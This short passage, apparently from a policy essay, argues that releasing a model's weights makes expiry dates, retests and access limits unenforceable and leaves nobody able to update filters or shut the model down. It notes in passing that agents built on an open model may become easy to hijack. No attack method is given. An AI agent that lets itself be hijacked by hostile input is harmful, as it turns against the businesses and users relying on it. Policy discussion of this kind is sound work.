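The same permanence means expiry dates, retests and narrower access cannot be enforced once the weights are public. A retest could still show that an agent built on the model has become easy to hijack, but each business using the agent would have to act on the warning itself. For harmful knowledge, the developer has to make its decision before release and consider everything people might do with the model for as long as copies exist. Regulators who shorten the lives of closed models should expect some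 customers to move to open-weight ones, where nobody will update the filters or shut down the model for them.
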